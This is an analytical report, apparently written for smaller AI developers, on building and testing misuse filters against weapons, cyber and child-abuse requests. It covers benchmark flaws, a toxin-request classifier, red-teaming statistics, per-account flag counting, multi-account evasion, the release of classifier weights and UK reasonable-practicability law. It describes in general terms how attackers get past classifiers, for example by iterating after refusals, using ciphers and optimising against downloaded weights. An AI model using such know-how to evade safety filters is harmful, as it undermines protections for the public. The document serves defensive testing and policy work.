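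Many labels are open to dispute. Choi and colleagues count a question about guaranteed profits from betting with several bookmakers as harmful, although they concede that the practice isn't always illegal. A filter against weapons and serious crime should let that question through, but would be marked wrong for doing so. Team members with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the language models that had assigned them. No medical or legal experts checked the labels in those fields. The team also discarded items when the models disagreed about the type of harm, which makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some of the borderline cases that are hardest to classify.

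Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a separate "controversial" label for borderline content. When ServiceNow counted that label as unsafe, without changing the classifier, recall rose from 87% to 94% and the false positive rate doubled from 9% to 18%.

Public test sets may also resemble the training data. Zhu and colleagues trained their classifier on data from Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuard, then tested it on the same four collections. Even if no item appears in both training and test, the classifier was still trained on similar texts labelled under the same rules. Choi and colleagues generated their training and test data with the same procedure. Without the specialised training data, their classifier's F1 on requests fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above the runner-up, WildGuard, at 84.4%. The specialised data account for nearly all of its lead, but the test can't show how much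 of this comes from better knowledge of the field and how much from familiarity with the generated style.

Finally, a classifier can score high by flagging too much. In Wu and colleagues' test, 57% of the requests are unsafe, so a program that flagged every request would have 100% recall and about 57% precision. Its F1 would be roughly 70%, higher than that of Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a small general model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored 80.3 for safety, well above OmniGuard-7B's 67.1. But it also flagged 93% of the harmless items in one set of image questions, and every text that had been replaced with a meaningless placeholder. Its balanced score was 32.3.

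These comparisons are good enough to rule out a weak candidate or to choose two or three for further testing. A difference of a few points between two classifiers is almost no help in predicting which one will work better on a developer's own service.

### Weapons and cyberattacks in public tests

Wu and colleagues sort harm into nine categories, and Wang and colleagues into ten. Both have a category for cybersecurity, but neither has one for CBRN weapons. A question about a nerve agent would presumably count as crime, physical harm or extremism, and its result would be averaged with those for other questions. The cybersecurity category in *TRACE* covers both unauthorised access and malicious code, and doesn't separate simple requests from those that would help a skilled attacker.

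One of ServiceNow's 11 sets, HarmBench, includes requests about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. ServiceNow reports recall only for the whole set: 90% for Llama Guard 4, 84% for ShieldGemma and 99% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The set's 299 requests cover many subjects, so too few concern any one kind of weapon to establish recall on it.

Biosecurity researchers have developed more specialised tests, most of which measure what a model knows or can do. These help estimate how dangerous the protected model would be without a filter, but they don't show whether a classifier would recognise a dangerous request.

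### A classifier for requests about toxins

One exception, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, August 2026), tested both models and filters. The researchers wrote 631 prompts that asked a model to design a toxic protein, and gave them to 32 models. They counted a response as a predicted risk only if the model complied, the result looked like a plausible protein, and a separate program predicted that it would be toxic. The researchers deliberately made none of the proteins, so these results are only computer predictions.

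The share of prompts that led to a predicted risk ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Twenty of the models refused fewer than 5% of the prompts. Refusal rates were a poor guide to risk, mainly because some models that comply can't design a plausible protein. For example, GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their risk rates were 24.1% and 24.4%. A smaller developer could use this kind of test to support a claim that its model is less capable and so needs a less strict filter.

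The team then built BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that checks only requests. They fine-tuned a language model trained on biomedical papers, using just 300 prompts about toxins and 300 about harmless proteins. It blocked all but seven of the 631 test prompts (98.9%) and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 300 other prompts about harmless proteins. With BioSafe-Guard, the predicted risk was at most 0.5% for every model.

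| Classifier | Toxin prompts blocked | Harmless protein prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| Same training data, general language model | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | about 84% | 11.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | about 25% | 9.3% |

The second classifier in the table did much worse than BioSafe-Guard on ordinary biology exam questions, although its results there are nearly as good. It cut one model's score on such an exam from 94.0% to 55.5%, so the classifier must have blocked about four questions in ten. BioSafe-Guard lowered the same score by only 0.8 points. Llama Guard 3 didn't lower the score, although it had blocked 11.3% of the harmless protein prompts. A developer therefore needs to test a classifier on several kinds of harmless material to find its false positives.

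When the researchers spread a request over several messages, BioSafe-Guard flagged 97.8% of the conversations by the third message. This figure is cumulative, so it includes conversations first flagged at the third message, when the model might already have answered the first two.

The 98.9% is probably higher than a service would see in practice, because the training and test prompts came from the same protein database and most of the test used one English template. The 1.0% may also underestimate how often some users' harmless prompts would be blocked, because the harmless prompts in the test were all about non-toxic proteins. Researchers also study toxins to develop antivenoms and painkillers, and a classifier that learned to block toxin design could block much of that work.

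BioSafe-Guard covers only one narrow part of biological misuse and does not cover chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Its training code is public, but applicants need individual approval to get the weights and prompts. It is encouraging for smaller developers that it took so little data to beat two general classifiers on a specialised subject.

### No published expert attack on an open classifier

Anthropic paid experts to attack its own filters with CBRN questions. None of the tests described so far, whether by a classifier's maker or by outsiders, did the same with an open classifier, though someone may have run such a test privately or published one elsewhere. Without results from such a test, a developer can't assume that an open classifier would resist experts as well as Anthropic's filters do.

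Fixed test sets are a poor substitute for testing the filter against the target. All 18 guard models in Wu and colleagues' test scored lower on disguised requests, and BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell from 98.9% to 92.0% when requests concealed their purpose.

### A test that a smaller developer can run

A useful test uses one fixed version of the filter, including its classifiers, thresholds, policies and surrounding software. Before testing, the developer also writes down what will count as a successful attack. It could adopt Anthropic's rule of more than five harmful answers out of eight, but it would need its own questions and experts to grade the answers.

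The developer then measures how often the filter flags harmless traffic. For a general assistant, the target is a flag rate of about 0.05%. In a sample of 100,000 exchanges, a filter with that rate would flag about 50 on average, but chance could easily produce anything from 36 to 64.

Ordinary biomedical questions need a separate sample, since the target flag rate for those is 0.4% or less. If the filter flags none of 750 questions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.4%. The 300 harmless prompts in the BioSafe-Guard study would have been too few to show this even if the classifier had flagged none. The sample should include exam questions, clinical cases and legitimate research on dangerous subjects, so that a problem with one kind of question doesn't go unnoticed.

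Next, the developer tests the filter on questions never used to train it or set its thresholds. Specialists in each field write harmful questions and pair each with a harmless one that uses similar terms. At least two specialists label every question before anyone sees the filter's result. They discuss disagreements, and the developer separately reports any questions they still disagree on.

Suppose the filter catches 190 of 200 harmful chemistry questions. Its measured recall is 95%, but with a sample of this size the true figure could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. This range applies only to questions like those in the sample. The developer should report results separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks.

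These questions lose their value if the developer keeps adjusting the filter to do better on them. One solution is to keep half of them sealed until the final test. The developer should also restrict access to the full set, because a good collection of dangerous questions could help an attacker.

The last and most expensive step is to pay people to attack the filter. The developer records every attempt, whether it succeeded, and the hours each tester spends. Testers need the same access as ordinary users and a reward large enough to keep them trying after early failures. They should attack the complete service, including the software around the classifiers. If the live service suspends accounts after repeated flags, the developer can run the test once with suspensions and once without to see how much protection they add.

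### How many failed attacks support a claim

If nobody succeeds, the developer can work out how high the true success rate could still be. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

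*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 3,000 attempts fail, for example, the developer can claim that at most about 1 in 1,000 attempts would succeed.

The hours in the table assume that testers make 114 attempts an hour, the pace of those who attacked Anthropic's newest filter. They made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours.

| Highest success rate claimed | Attempts needed, with no success | Hours of testing |
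|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 260 |
| 1 in 53,000 (measured for Anthropic's oldest version) | 160,000 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 198,000 (measured for Anthropic's newest version) | 594,000 | 5,200 |

A small company could manage 260 hours of testing, but 5,200 hours would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Anthropic's test had one success, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so its 198,000 attempts support only a claim of about 1 in 42,000.

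To pass, a filter also has to be considerably better than claimed. If the true success rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, testers who make 30,000 attempts will succeed three times on average, and the filter has only a 5% chance of stopping every attempt. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, that chance rises to about 74%. The developer should therefore plan to claim a success rate well above the one it expects.

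If a tester succeeds and the developer retrains the classifier, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier attempts tested the old version and a change that closes one gap can open another. The developer can first run the recorded attacks against the new version, which takes almost no work but checks only for known weaknesses.

### Attackers learn from failed attempts

The rule of three holds only if attempts are independent and representative of real attackers' attempts. Paid testers' attempts are neither. Testers study each refusal, change their approach and try again, so the thousandth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The one vulnerability in Anthropic's newest filter took 30 hours of work to find. A developer could collect 3,000 failed attempts in 26 hours and stop before any tester had worked that long.

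Many attempts may also be small variations on the same idea, and a thousand of these provide much less evidence than a thousand different ideas. Once a tester finds a strategy that works, further attempts with it will probably succeed too. A rate of 1 success in 10,000 attempts therefore doesn't mean that an attacker who keeps trying will get one harmful answer for every 10,000 requests.

Counting testers instead of attempts avoids part of the problem. If 20 people each spend 40 hours on the filter and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of similar people would succeed in the same time. This sounds much weaker than a claim based on tens of thousands of attempts, but it is closer to what the developer wants to know. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1.6% for Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which 183 participants failed to defeat.

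Even this figure applies only to people like the testers. Outside experts showed this when they defeated Anthropic's cascade. A developer should report how many testers had specialist knowledge, how many had broken a filter before, what tools they used and how long each worked. A claim that ten experienced attackers failed in 400 hours is easier to judge than a success rate with no description of who tried.

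### What an outside assessor adds

A developer that writes the questions, chooses the testers and grades the answers can unintentionally make its filter look better than it is. An outside assessor can take over these tasks. The assessor gets access to the fixed version of the filter, keeps the sealed questions, counts the attempts and decides which attacks succeeded. The contract should let the assessor publish the main results even if they are bad, withholding only details that would help attackers.

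An assessor may also notice mistakes in the setup. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, the results clearly differed between configurations with and without biology classifiers. A smaller developer could have such classifiers turned off on its live service without knowing it.

The assessor can also compare the smaller developer's service directly with a leading developer's by sending both the same questions. Anthropic's tests used its own questions and graders, so a smaller developer's results on different questions aren't strictly comparable. The assessor should get the leading developer's permission before sending the questions, because repeated dangerous requests can lead to a suspended account.

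The developer doesn't have to repeat the whole test after every change. It can run the harmless sample and the expert questions automatically whenever it changes a threshold or policy, but it needs another round of paid attacks when it adopts a new classifier or a more capable protected model.

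## What cannot be downloaded: data, experts, traffic and enforcement

A smaller developer can download classifiers and much of the software around them, but not specialists who know what a weapons maker would need, a record of past attacks, or conversations with real users. It also needs staff to repair the filter when someone gets past it and to deal with users who keep trying. Leading developers keep most of their data private, so a smaller one has to buy its own or find substitutes.

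### Expert rules and questions

Specialists have to write a weapons filter's rules and test questions and grade the answers. Developers keep this work private because it could help attackers. For example, a grading rubric lists what a useful answer has to contain.

The main cost is wages. Suppose a developer wants 200 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. If writing a pair takes 30 minutes and two specialists each spend 10 minutes labelling it, the 1,000 pairs take about 830 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $125,000, compared with the $48 estimated earlier for the final training run of the smaller HaloGuard classifier.

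A developer can start with the subject where its model is most capable, which would cost $25,000. It can adapt the constitutions Anthropic published in 2025 and apply for access to restricted material, such as the toxin prompts behind BioSafe-Guard.

Using a leading developer's model to label examples would save more time but may break that developer's terms. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that from 20 November 2026, OpenAI explicitly forbids customers from training competing systems on its models' output, including labels, scores and corrections. A safety classifier might not count as a competing system, but a smaller developer should ask OpenAI first. The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss-safeguard has no such condition.

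### Records of past attacks

Anthropic can test a new classifier on old attacks before it pays anyone to find new ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested the linear probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Separating the data by tester is sensible because people reuse their own tricks, so a classifier trained on half of one person's attempts might recognise the other half by their style and look stronger than it is.

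Collecting 7,000 attempts would take about 61 hours at the pace of the testers who attacked Anthropic's newest filter, and would cost about $6,100 at an assumed $100 an hour. But the most useful attempts are the ones that succeed, and these are rare, so they take far longer to collect. Anthropic's testers found 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 1.7 million attempts across four versions of the filter. Publishing those 21 attacks would help people defeat any filter with similar weaknesses.

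Public collections of jailbreaks are a partial substitute, but many classifiers have probably seen similar attacks in training. A developer can also run its own bounty and save every attempt along with a code for the person who made it. It can get help running the programme. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for security flaws, gave Anthropic substantial operational support.

### Real traffic

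Real conversations show how often a filter flags ordinary users and which users it disrupts most. Companies can't publish these conversations without exposing their users, and they can't always use them freely themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), OpenAI doesn't keep the prompts and answers of eligible business customers who choose zero data retention, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they agree.

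Leading developers may also rely less on real traffic than expected. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic might improve future versions. A smaller developer mainly lacks real traffic for setting thresholds and checking the results.

A developer can use WildChat to set the first threshold, then correct it after launch using the service's own traffic. A service with 5,000 exchanges a day would take 20 days to collect the 100,000 needed for a reasonably precise flag rate. The developer could open the service to a limited group of users during that time, so a badly chosen threshold affects fewer people.

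### The people who repair the filter

When someone gets past the classifier, staff have to reproduce the attack, generate similar harmful and harmless examples, retrain the classifier, reset its thresholds and check that it doesn't flag ordinary users more often. Without these repairs, attackers can make rapid progress, as they did in the last two days of Anthropic's public demonstration.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, which gives an idea of how many people such a system takes to build. Fourteen worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and others ran the red-teaming or monitored the classifiers on live traffic. Many of the 29 presumably had other work too, and a company that starts from open classifiers needs fewer people. But even two engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $400,000 a year, compared with $10,000 to $27,000 a year for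 the cheapest cascades priced earlier.

Changing a rule takes less work when the classifier takes a written policy as input, but editing the policy won't help if the classifier can't decode a new cipher. Until someone retrains the classifier, the developer can block the cipher with a simple text pattern or send all coded messages to review.

### Counting flags by user

A developer with a mediocre classifier can still catch a persistent attacker by counting flags for each account. Suppose staff review any account with three flags in a week. If each harmful attempt has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker's account reaches review is:

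| Recall on each attempt | After 10 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If false flags fell at random on 0.05% of messages, only about three of 50,000 ordinary users who send 20 messages a day would reach three flags in a week. The real number would be higher, because people who work with dangerous subjects trigger false flags more often.

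Counting flags works best while an attacker is still looking for a jailbreak, because the classifier stops flagging the account once one works. If a run of flags suddenly ends, the user may have given up or succeeded, so reviewers should read what they did after the last flag.

The developer also has to decide on penalties. In November 2026, OpenAI announced graduated penalties for ChatGPT users who seek sexual material involving children. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI first removes the conversation, warns the user and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account and a report to the police. A smaller developer can copy this system for other kinds of misuse, but a 24-hour suspension may be too mild for someone who asks for help with a weapon.

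Reporting weapons misuse takes more preparation than reporting child abuse images. In the United States, companies report those images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs a central reporting system. There seems to be no equivalent system for reporting attempts to build weapons, so a developer should agree with its lawyers in advance which authority to contact and what user data it may hand over.

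### One operator, thousands of accounts

An attacker can stay below any limit on flags per account by using many accounts. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, when a group tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning to train another model. Infobae reports that OpenAI recorded 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 accounts in two days, an average of fewer than four per account. An investigation then found a related group of more than 15,000 users. The activity began on 1 July, and OpenAI had stopped it completely by 28 July.

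This was an attempt to copy a model, but people seeking help with weapons could spread their requests in the same way. OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and extended its monitoring of linked networks. A smaller developer can look for accounts that share a payment card, device, network address or unusual piece of text. But it will see less than OpenAI does, because one operator may divide the work among several companies.

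Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. If a document check cost $2, checking 50,000 users would cost $100,000, while checking only the 500 who want fewer restrictions would cost $1,000. Checking everyone would also drive away honest users who don't want to hand over a passport.

A leading developer may not know who its users are if they reach its models through another company. OpenAI's new policy requires services that give customers direct access to its models to get permission first. Companies that only build a model into their own product don't need permission, but they still have to monitor their own users.

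Linking requests also conflicts with privacy promises. OpenAI's existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention check each request separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. In a planned version, the content would instead sit on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a signal indicating the type of suspected misuse, and the customer can use its own records to investigate and appeal. A small company that hosts its own model could keep flagged conversations for a few weeks, as long as it tells users.

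### One model under different safeguards

Even a perfect reading of a request may not reveal whether it is harmful, because a security tester and an attacker can ask the same question about breaking into a server. Some leading developers therefore apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model released under different safeguards. OpenAI has restricted its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company also loosened restrictions on GPT-5.6-cyber for trusted researchers.

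The benefit of knowing the user follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier has a likelihood ratio of 100, meaning it flags malicious users' requests 100 times as often as honest users'. If one in 1,000 members of the public who ask about server attacks is malicious, a flag raises the probability of malice to about 9%. If only one in 100,000 vetted security workers is malicious, the same flag raises it to about 0.1%. A developer might therefore block the member of the public and let the security worker continue.

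Access tiers also let a developer give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that security teams have a brief advantage and should use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. Using the same filter for everyone would slow those teams down if it were strict and help attackers if it were loose.

A smaller developer can offer a strict filter by default and a looser one to customers who apply for it. It may know its customers better than a leading developer. A company that sells to 40 security firms can sign a contract with each and call someone when a request looks odd, whereas a host that accepts anonymous sign-ups has to treat every user as a stranger. Vetted accounts need strong login security, because anyone who steals one also gets the looser filter.

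### Free tools for review and enforcement

ROOST's free software saves developers much of the programming this work requires. Osprey, the rules engine, acts on patterns of abuse in real time. Coop, the review console, has queues for flagged content, automatic enforcement rules, analytics, appeals and built-in reporting to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Developers run Coop on their own machines, so they don't have to send flagged conversations to another company.

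In a misuse filter, the classifier could send each flag to Osprey, where a rule counts flags by account and sends any account with three in a week to a review queue in Coop. A reviewer reads the account's conversations and decides what to do, and Coop handles any appeal from the user. The developer still has to write the rule and connect its classifier to Osprey.

The three models Roblox contributed in August 2026 provide some of the experience that a new company lacks. One of them, Sentinel, looks for early signs of child endangerment, PocketGamer.biz reports. Nearly 70% of the cases Roblox detected in the year to 7 August came from this early detection. Another model finds attempts to share personal information through misspellings and coded language, and its F1 score rose from 63.41 to 90.52 in the latest version.

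Roblox also announced a test set of synthetic conversations designed to imitate users' attempts to evade the personal-information filter. Companies can learn from these conversations without reading any child's messages. This approach is less suitable for weapons, because a synthetic conversation about making a nerve agent can be as dangerous as a real one if the chemistry is right.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

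Companies have gone further in sharing private data on child abuse than on other subjects. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary developer can't collect them to train a classifier. NCMEC holds material from past cases under strict access controls. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test a classifier on this material.

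OpenAI released the classifier on 16 November 2026 through its API, free to organisations that apply and are approved. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that provides both, so an approved organisation doesn't have to pay for any of the software. Reviewers still need training, and UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports that OpenAI won't give the classifier to individual developers who lack training in this kind of review.

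The classifier seems to save reviewers a lot of work. In OpenAI's early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on production images as new abuse material. If both figures describe the same kind of traffic, about 37% of the existing tool's flags were correct (0.72 × 0.52). OpenAI ran the tests, and other services may get different results because their users upload different images.

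The tests also showed that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. ROOST notes that the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better. A small developer couldn't have measured the gap between racial groups itself, because it can't legally assemble the test images.

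A company that isn't approved has other options. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images for review, and a service from the Internet Watch Foundation that helps eligible small businesses recognise known abuse images. Large companies use shared tools too, and OpenAI has checked uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit.

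### Sharing data on weapons and cyber misuse

Some of the same arrangements could work for weapons. A trusted institution would hold the dangerous questions and attack records, a company would train a classifier on them, and approved developers would send it text to check. Government institutes already do part of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with the research organisation FAR.AI, attacked versions of Anthropic's filter for the company. A smaller developer can benefit from their expertise only through what it learns from the published paper.

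Leading companies can also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry alliance. OpenAI shared its findings on the July extraction campaign with other developers through the Forum and also informed governments. Members could share warnings about weapons or cyber misuse the same way, but these wouldn't automatically reach a small company outside the alliance. A Forum report on members' safeguards suggests that companies building on members' models may also need classifiers and user monitoring, which is useful general advice but doesn't replace a list of recent attacks.

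Sharing attack records is difficult even among companies that trust each other, because a recipient with poor security could leak the whole collection. It would be safer for the company that holds the records to run a smaller developer's classifier on the attacks and return only the recall for each subject. The developer would learn where its filter is weak without receiving anything dangerous, though it would still need its own examples to fix the problem.

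### Whether to release the strongest classifiers

Developers could share more by releasing the weights of their best classifiers, but they disagree about whether this is wise. ROOST wants safety tools to be open, shared and auditable, and argues that they shouldn't be available only to large companies. It also warns that if regulators tighten child safety rules and tools don't improve, only established companies may be able to comply. Meta, Google and Roblox have released classifiers in keeping with this view. Anthropic withholds its weights and some details of its method to protect its own system, and the researchers behind BioSafe-Guard approve each applicant individually. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard but kept the stronger Safety Reasoner private.

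The argument against release is that attackers can search for jailbreaks cheaply on their own copy of the classifier. At the speed estimated earlier for Llama Guard 4, an attacker with one rented H100 could make 198,000 attempts, as many as testers made on Anthropic's newest filter, in about seven hours for about $20. No one would see the flagged attempts or close the attacker's account. With the weights, the attacker can also calculate which changes to a text lower its score, instead of guessing.

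An attacker who gets past a downloaded copy of the classifier must still get a useful answer from the protected model, and the live service may have other checks. Secrecy also has limits, since people defeated Anthropic's demonstration within a week without seeing the weights. Outsiders can test an open classifier thoroughly, as Wu and colleagues did with 18 of them, and find weaknesses that its makers missed. But a repaired version protects only the services that install it, and attackers can keep studying the old one.

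A leading developer might be able to release an older separate classifier and limit the damage to its own service by keeping its probe private. A probe and a separate classifier tend to miss different attacks, so an attack developed on the released classifier would be less likely to work on a probe inside the protected model than on a private classifier with the same training.

The classifier's developer could also host it for approved companies, as OpenAI does for abuse images. Attackers would get no copy, and the host could notice a customer testing jailbreaks. But smaller developers would have to send users' conversations to a competitor and trust it not to raise the price or withdraw the service. For hate speech or fraud, release is probably better, because one missed message does limited harm. For weapons, hosted access looks safer for now. It would help to test this by giving one group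 of paid attackers the weights and another only the live service, then comparing how long each takes to find a jailbreak.

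## What free tools change in the standard a smaller developer can be held to

A company that ran an AI service without a misuse filter could once say that building one cost too much. That excuse is weaker now that the company can download classifiers and run a cascade for less than $100 a day. British safety law has an established test for when a precaution costs too much to require. The courts developed it for workplaces such as mines and factories, but it is a useful analogy for AI filters even where it doesn't bind the developer.

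### The test of reasonable practicability

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. CASCAIDr's summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 obliged a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of its roads secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to secure them. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

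Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still bases its guidance on this case. Its inspectors presume that a company should take a safety measure unless the company can show why not. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between those extremes, HSE has no formula, only the principle that the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the cost must be to justify skipping the measure.

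HSE ignores a company's size and finances when it applies the test, because it wants to treat competitors equally. A smaller developer couldn't defend itself by saying that it has less money than OpenAI, but it could argue that its service poses less risk, since that changes what the measure achieves.

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) rarely weigh a risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. They usually compare what a company does with "relevant good practice", which *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (HSE, 2003) defines as standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Good practice can change when a control gets cheaper, and free classifiers may make misuse filters cheaper. When a new technology has no recognised good practice, HSE compares risk and sacrifice directly.

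The trade magazine SHP reports that in a later case, *Baker*, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In his view, the statute requires an employer only to do what was reasonably practicable, but HSE's guidance still uses the stricter test.

### The argument from free tools

Applied to misuse filters, the argument runs as follows:

1. Filters like those of the leading developers prevent a good deal of serious misuse.
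2. Open tools make much of such a filter cheap.
3. A developer should take a precaution against serious misuse unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
4. Therefore, a developer whose model could help with serious misuse can't use cost as an excuse for having no filter.

The evidence for premise 1 is good but limited. In Anthropic's first tests, classifiers stopped most of the machine-written jailbreaks that worked on the model without them. But these tests count blocked answers, and nobody has measured how many real attacks the filters have prevented. Some people who are blocked will switch to a model they can download and run without a filter, and if that model is just as capable, the filter has removed little risk.

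California's main AI safety law partly rules out this last point as an excuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. A developer covered by the law therefore can't excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information, though it could cite a textbook that does.

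Premise 2 is true of the software and most of the computing, but it concerns different filters from premise 1. Anthropic's results come from classifiers that nobody else can download, and the data and expert work behind them are still expensive. The argument therefore needs evidence that the open classifiers themselves prevent misuse. ServiceNow's comparison provides some, since gpt-oss-safeguard caught most of the harmful items in it. This supports the claim that a free filter stops many casual attempts, but not that it stops an expert who spends a week trying to get past it.

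Premise 3 is a rule of British workplace law, and a developer elsewhere could reject it. But the argument needs little more than the weaker principle that a company should take cheap precautions against grave harm, which would be harder to reject. The conclusion is only that a developer can't use cost to justify having no filter, and it doesn't specify how good the filter has to be.

### Applying the test to three steps

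To see how much further the test goes, suppose that one serious incident would do $1 billion of damage, and write the test like this:

the developer may leave out a measure only if *C* > *D* × *H* × *r*

*C* is the yearly cost of the measure, *H* is the harm from one incident, and *r* is how much the measure lowers the yearly chance of an incident. *D* is what HSE calls the proportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no value for it, so the 10 used here is an assumption.

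The table compares two imaginary services. Without a filter, the lower-risk service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident each year and the higher-risk service has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Installing open classifiers halves the risk. The developer can then halve the remaining risk by training a classifier on its own rules. Alternatively, it can pay testers to attack the filter and then fix the flaws they find, which removes a fifth of the remaining risk if the testers work for 260 hours and half if they work for 5,200.

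| Step | Yearly cost | Reduction needed | Lower-risk service | Higher-risk service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install open classifiers | $127,000 | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 20,000, so required | 1 in 2,000, so required |
| Train its own classifier | $425,000 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 40,000, so not required | 1 in 4,000, so required |
| Paid attacks, 260 hours | $51,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000, so required | 1 in 10,000, so required |
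| Paid attacks, 5,200 hours | $545,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 40,000, so not required | 1 in 4,000, so required |

The costs combine the earlier estimates for computing, engineers, specialists and testers, assuming that the service blocks flagged exchanges automatically and that half an engineer's time is enough to run the open classifiers.

Installing an open classifier passes the test in both cases because the tools are free. But HSE also counts lost productivity as part of the sacrifice, such as when a safety guard slows down a machine. A filter similarly loses business when it refuses legitimate questions, so a developer might reasonably reject a classifier that wrongly flags one exchange in nine, but would still have to look for a better one.

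The case for training a classifier is less clear, because the open one has already removed part of the risk. A developer could also narrow the gap cheaply by writing a good policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, leaving less for a new classifier to achieve. But where several options pass the test, HSE expects a company to choose the one that leaves the least risk, so the developer can't stop at the policy just because it is cheap.

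The short programme of paid attacks is surprisingly good value. It costs less than half as much as running the open classifiers and may be the only way to find out whether they work, but it reduces risk only if someone repairs the weaknesses it finds. A developer would need the long programme to support a claim that its filter matches Anthropic's measured robustness, though the developer of the lower-risk service could justify leaving it out.

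The result also depends heavily on *D*. If *D* were 1, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the lower-risk service wouldn't have to take any of the four steps, but the higher-risk service would still have to install open classifiers and pay for the short round of attacks. The disagreement over the word "gross" therefore matters most for companies whose models pose a small but real risk.

A very small service that handles 5,000 exchanges a day instead of a million would pay less than a dollar a day for hosted classifiers, but its costs for engineers and testers would not fall 200-fold. If its risk were 200 times smaller, almost any fixed cost would be disproportionate. But risk may not shrink in proportion to traffic, because an attacker needs only one service that answers, and a small one with no filter may be the most attractive.

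### Objections

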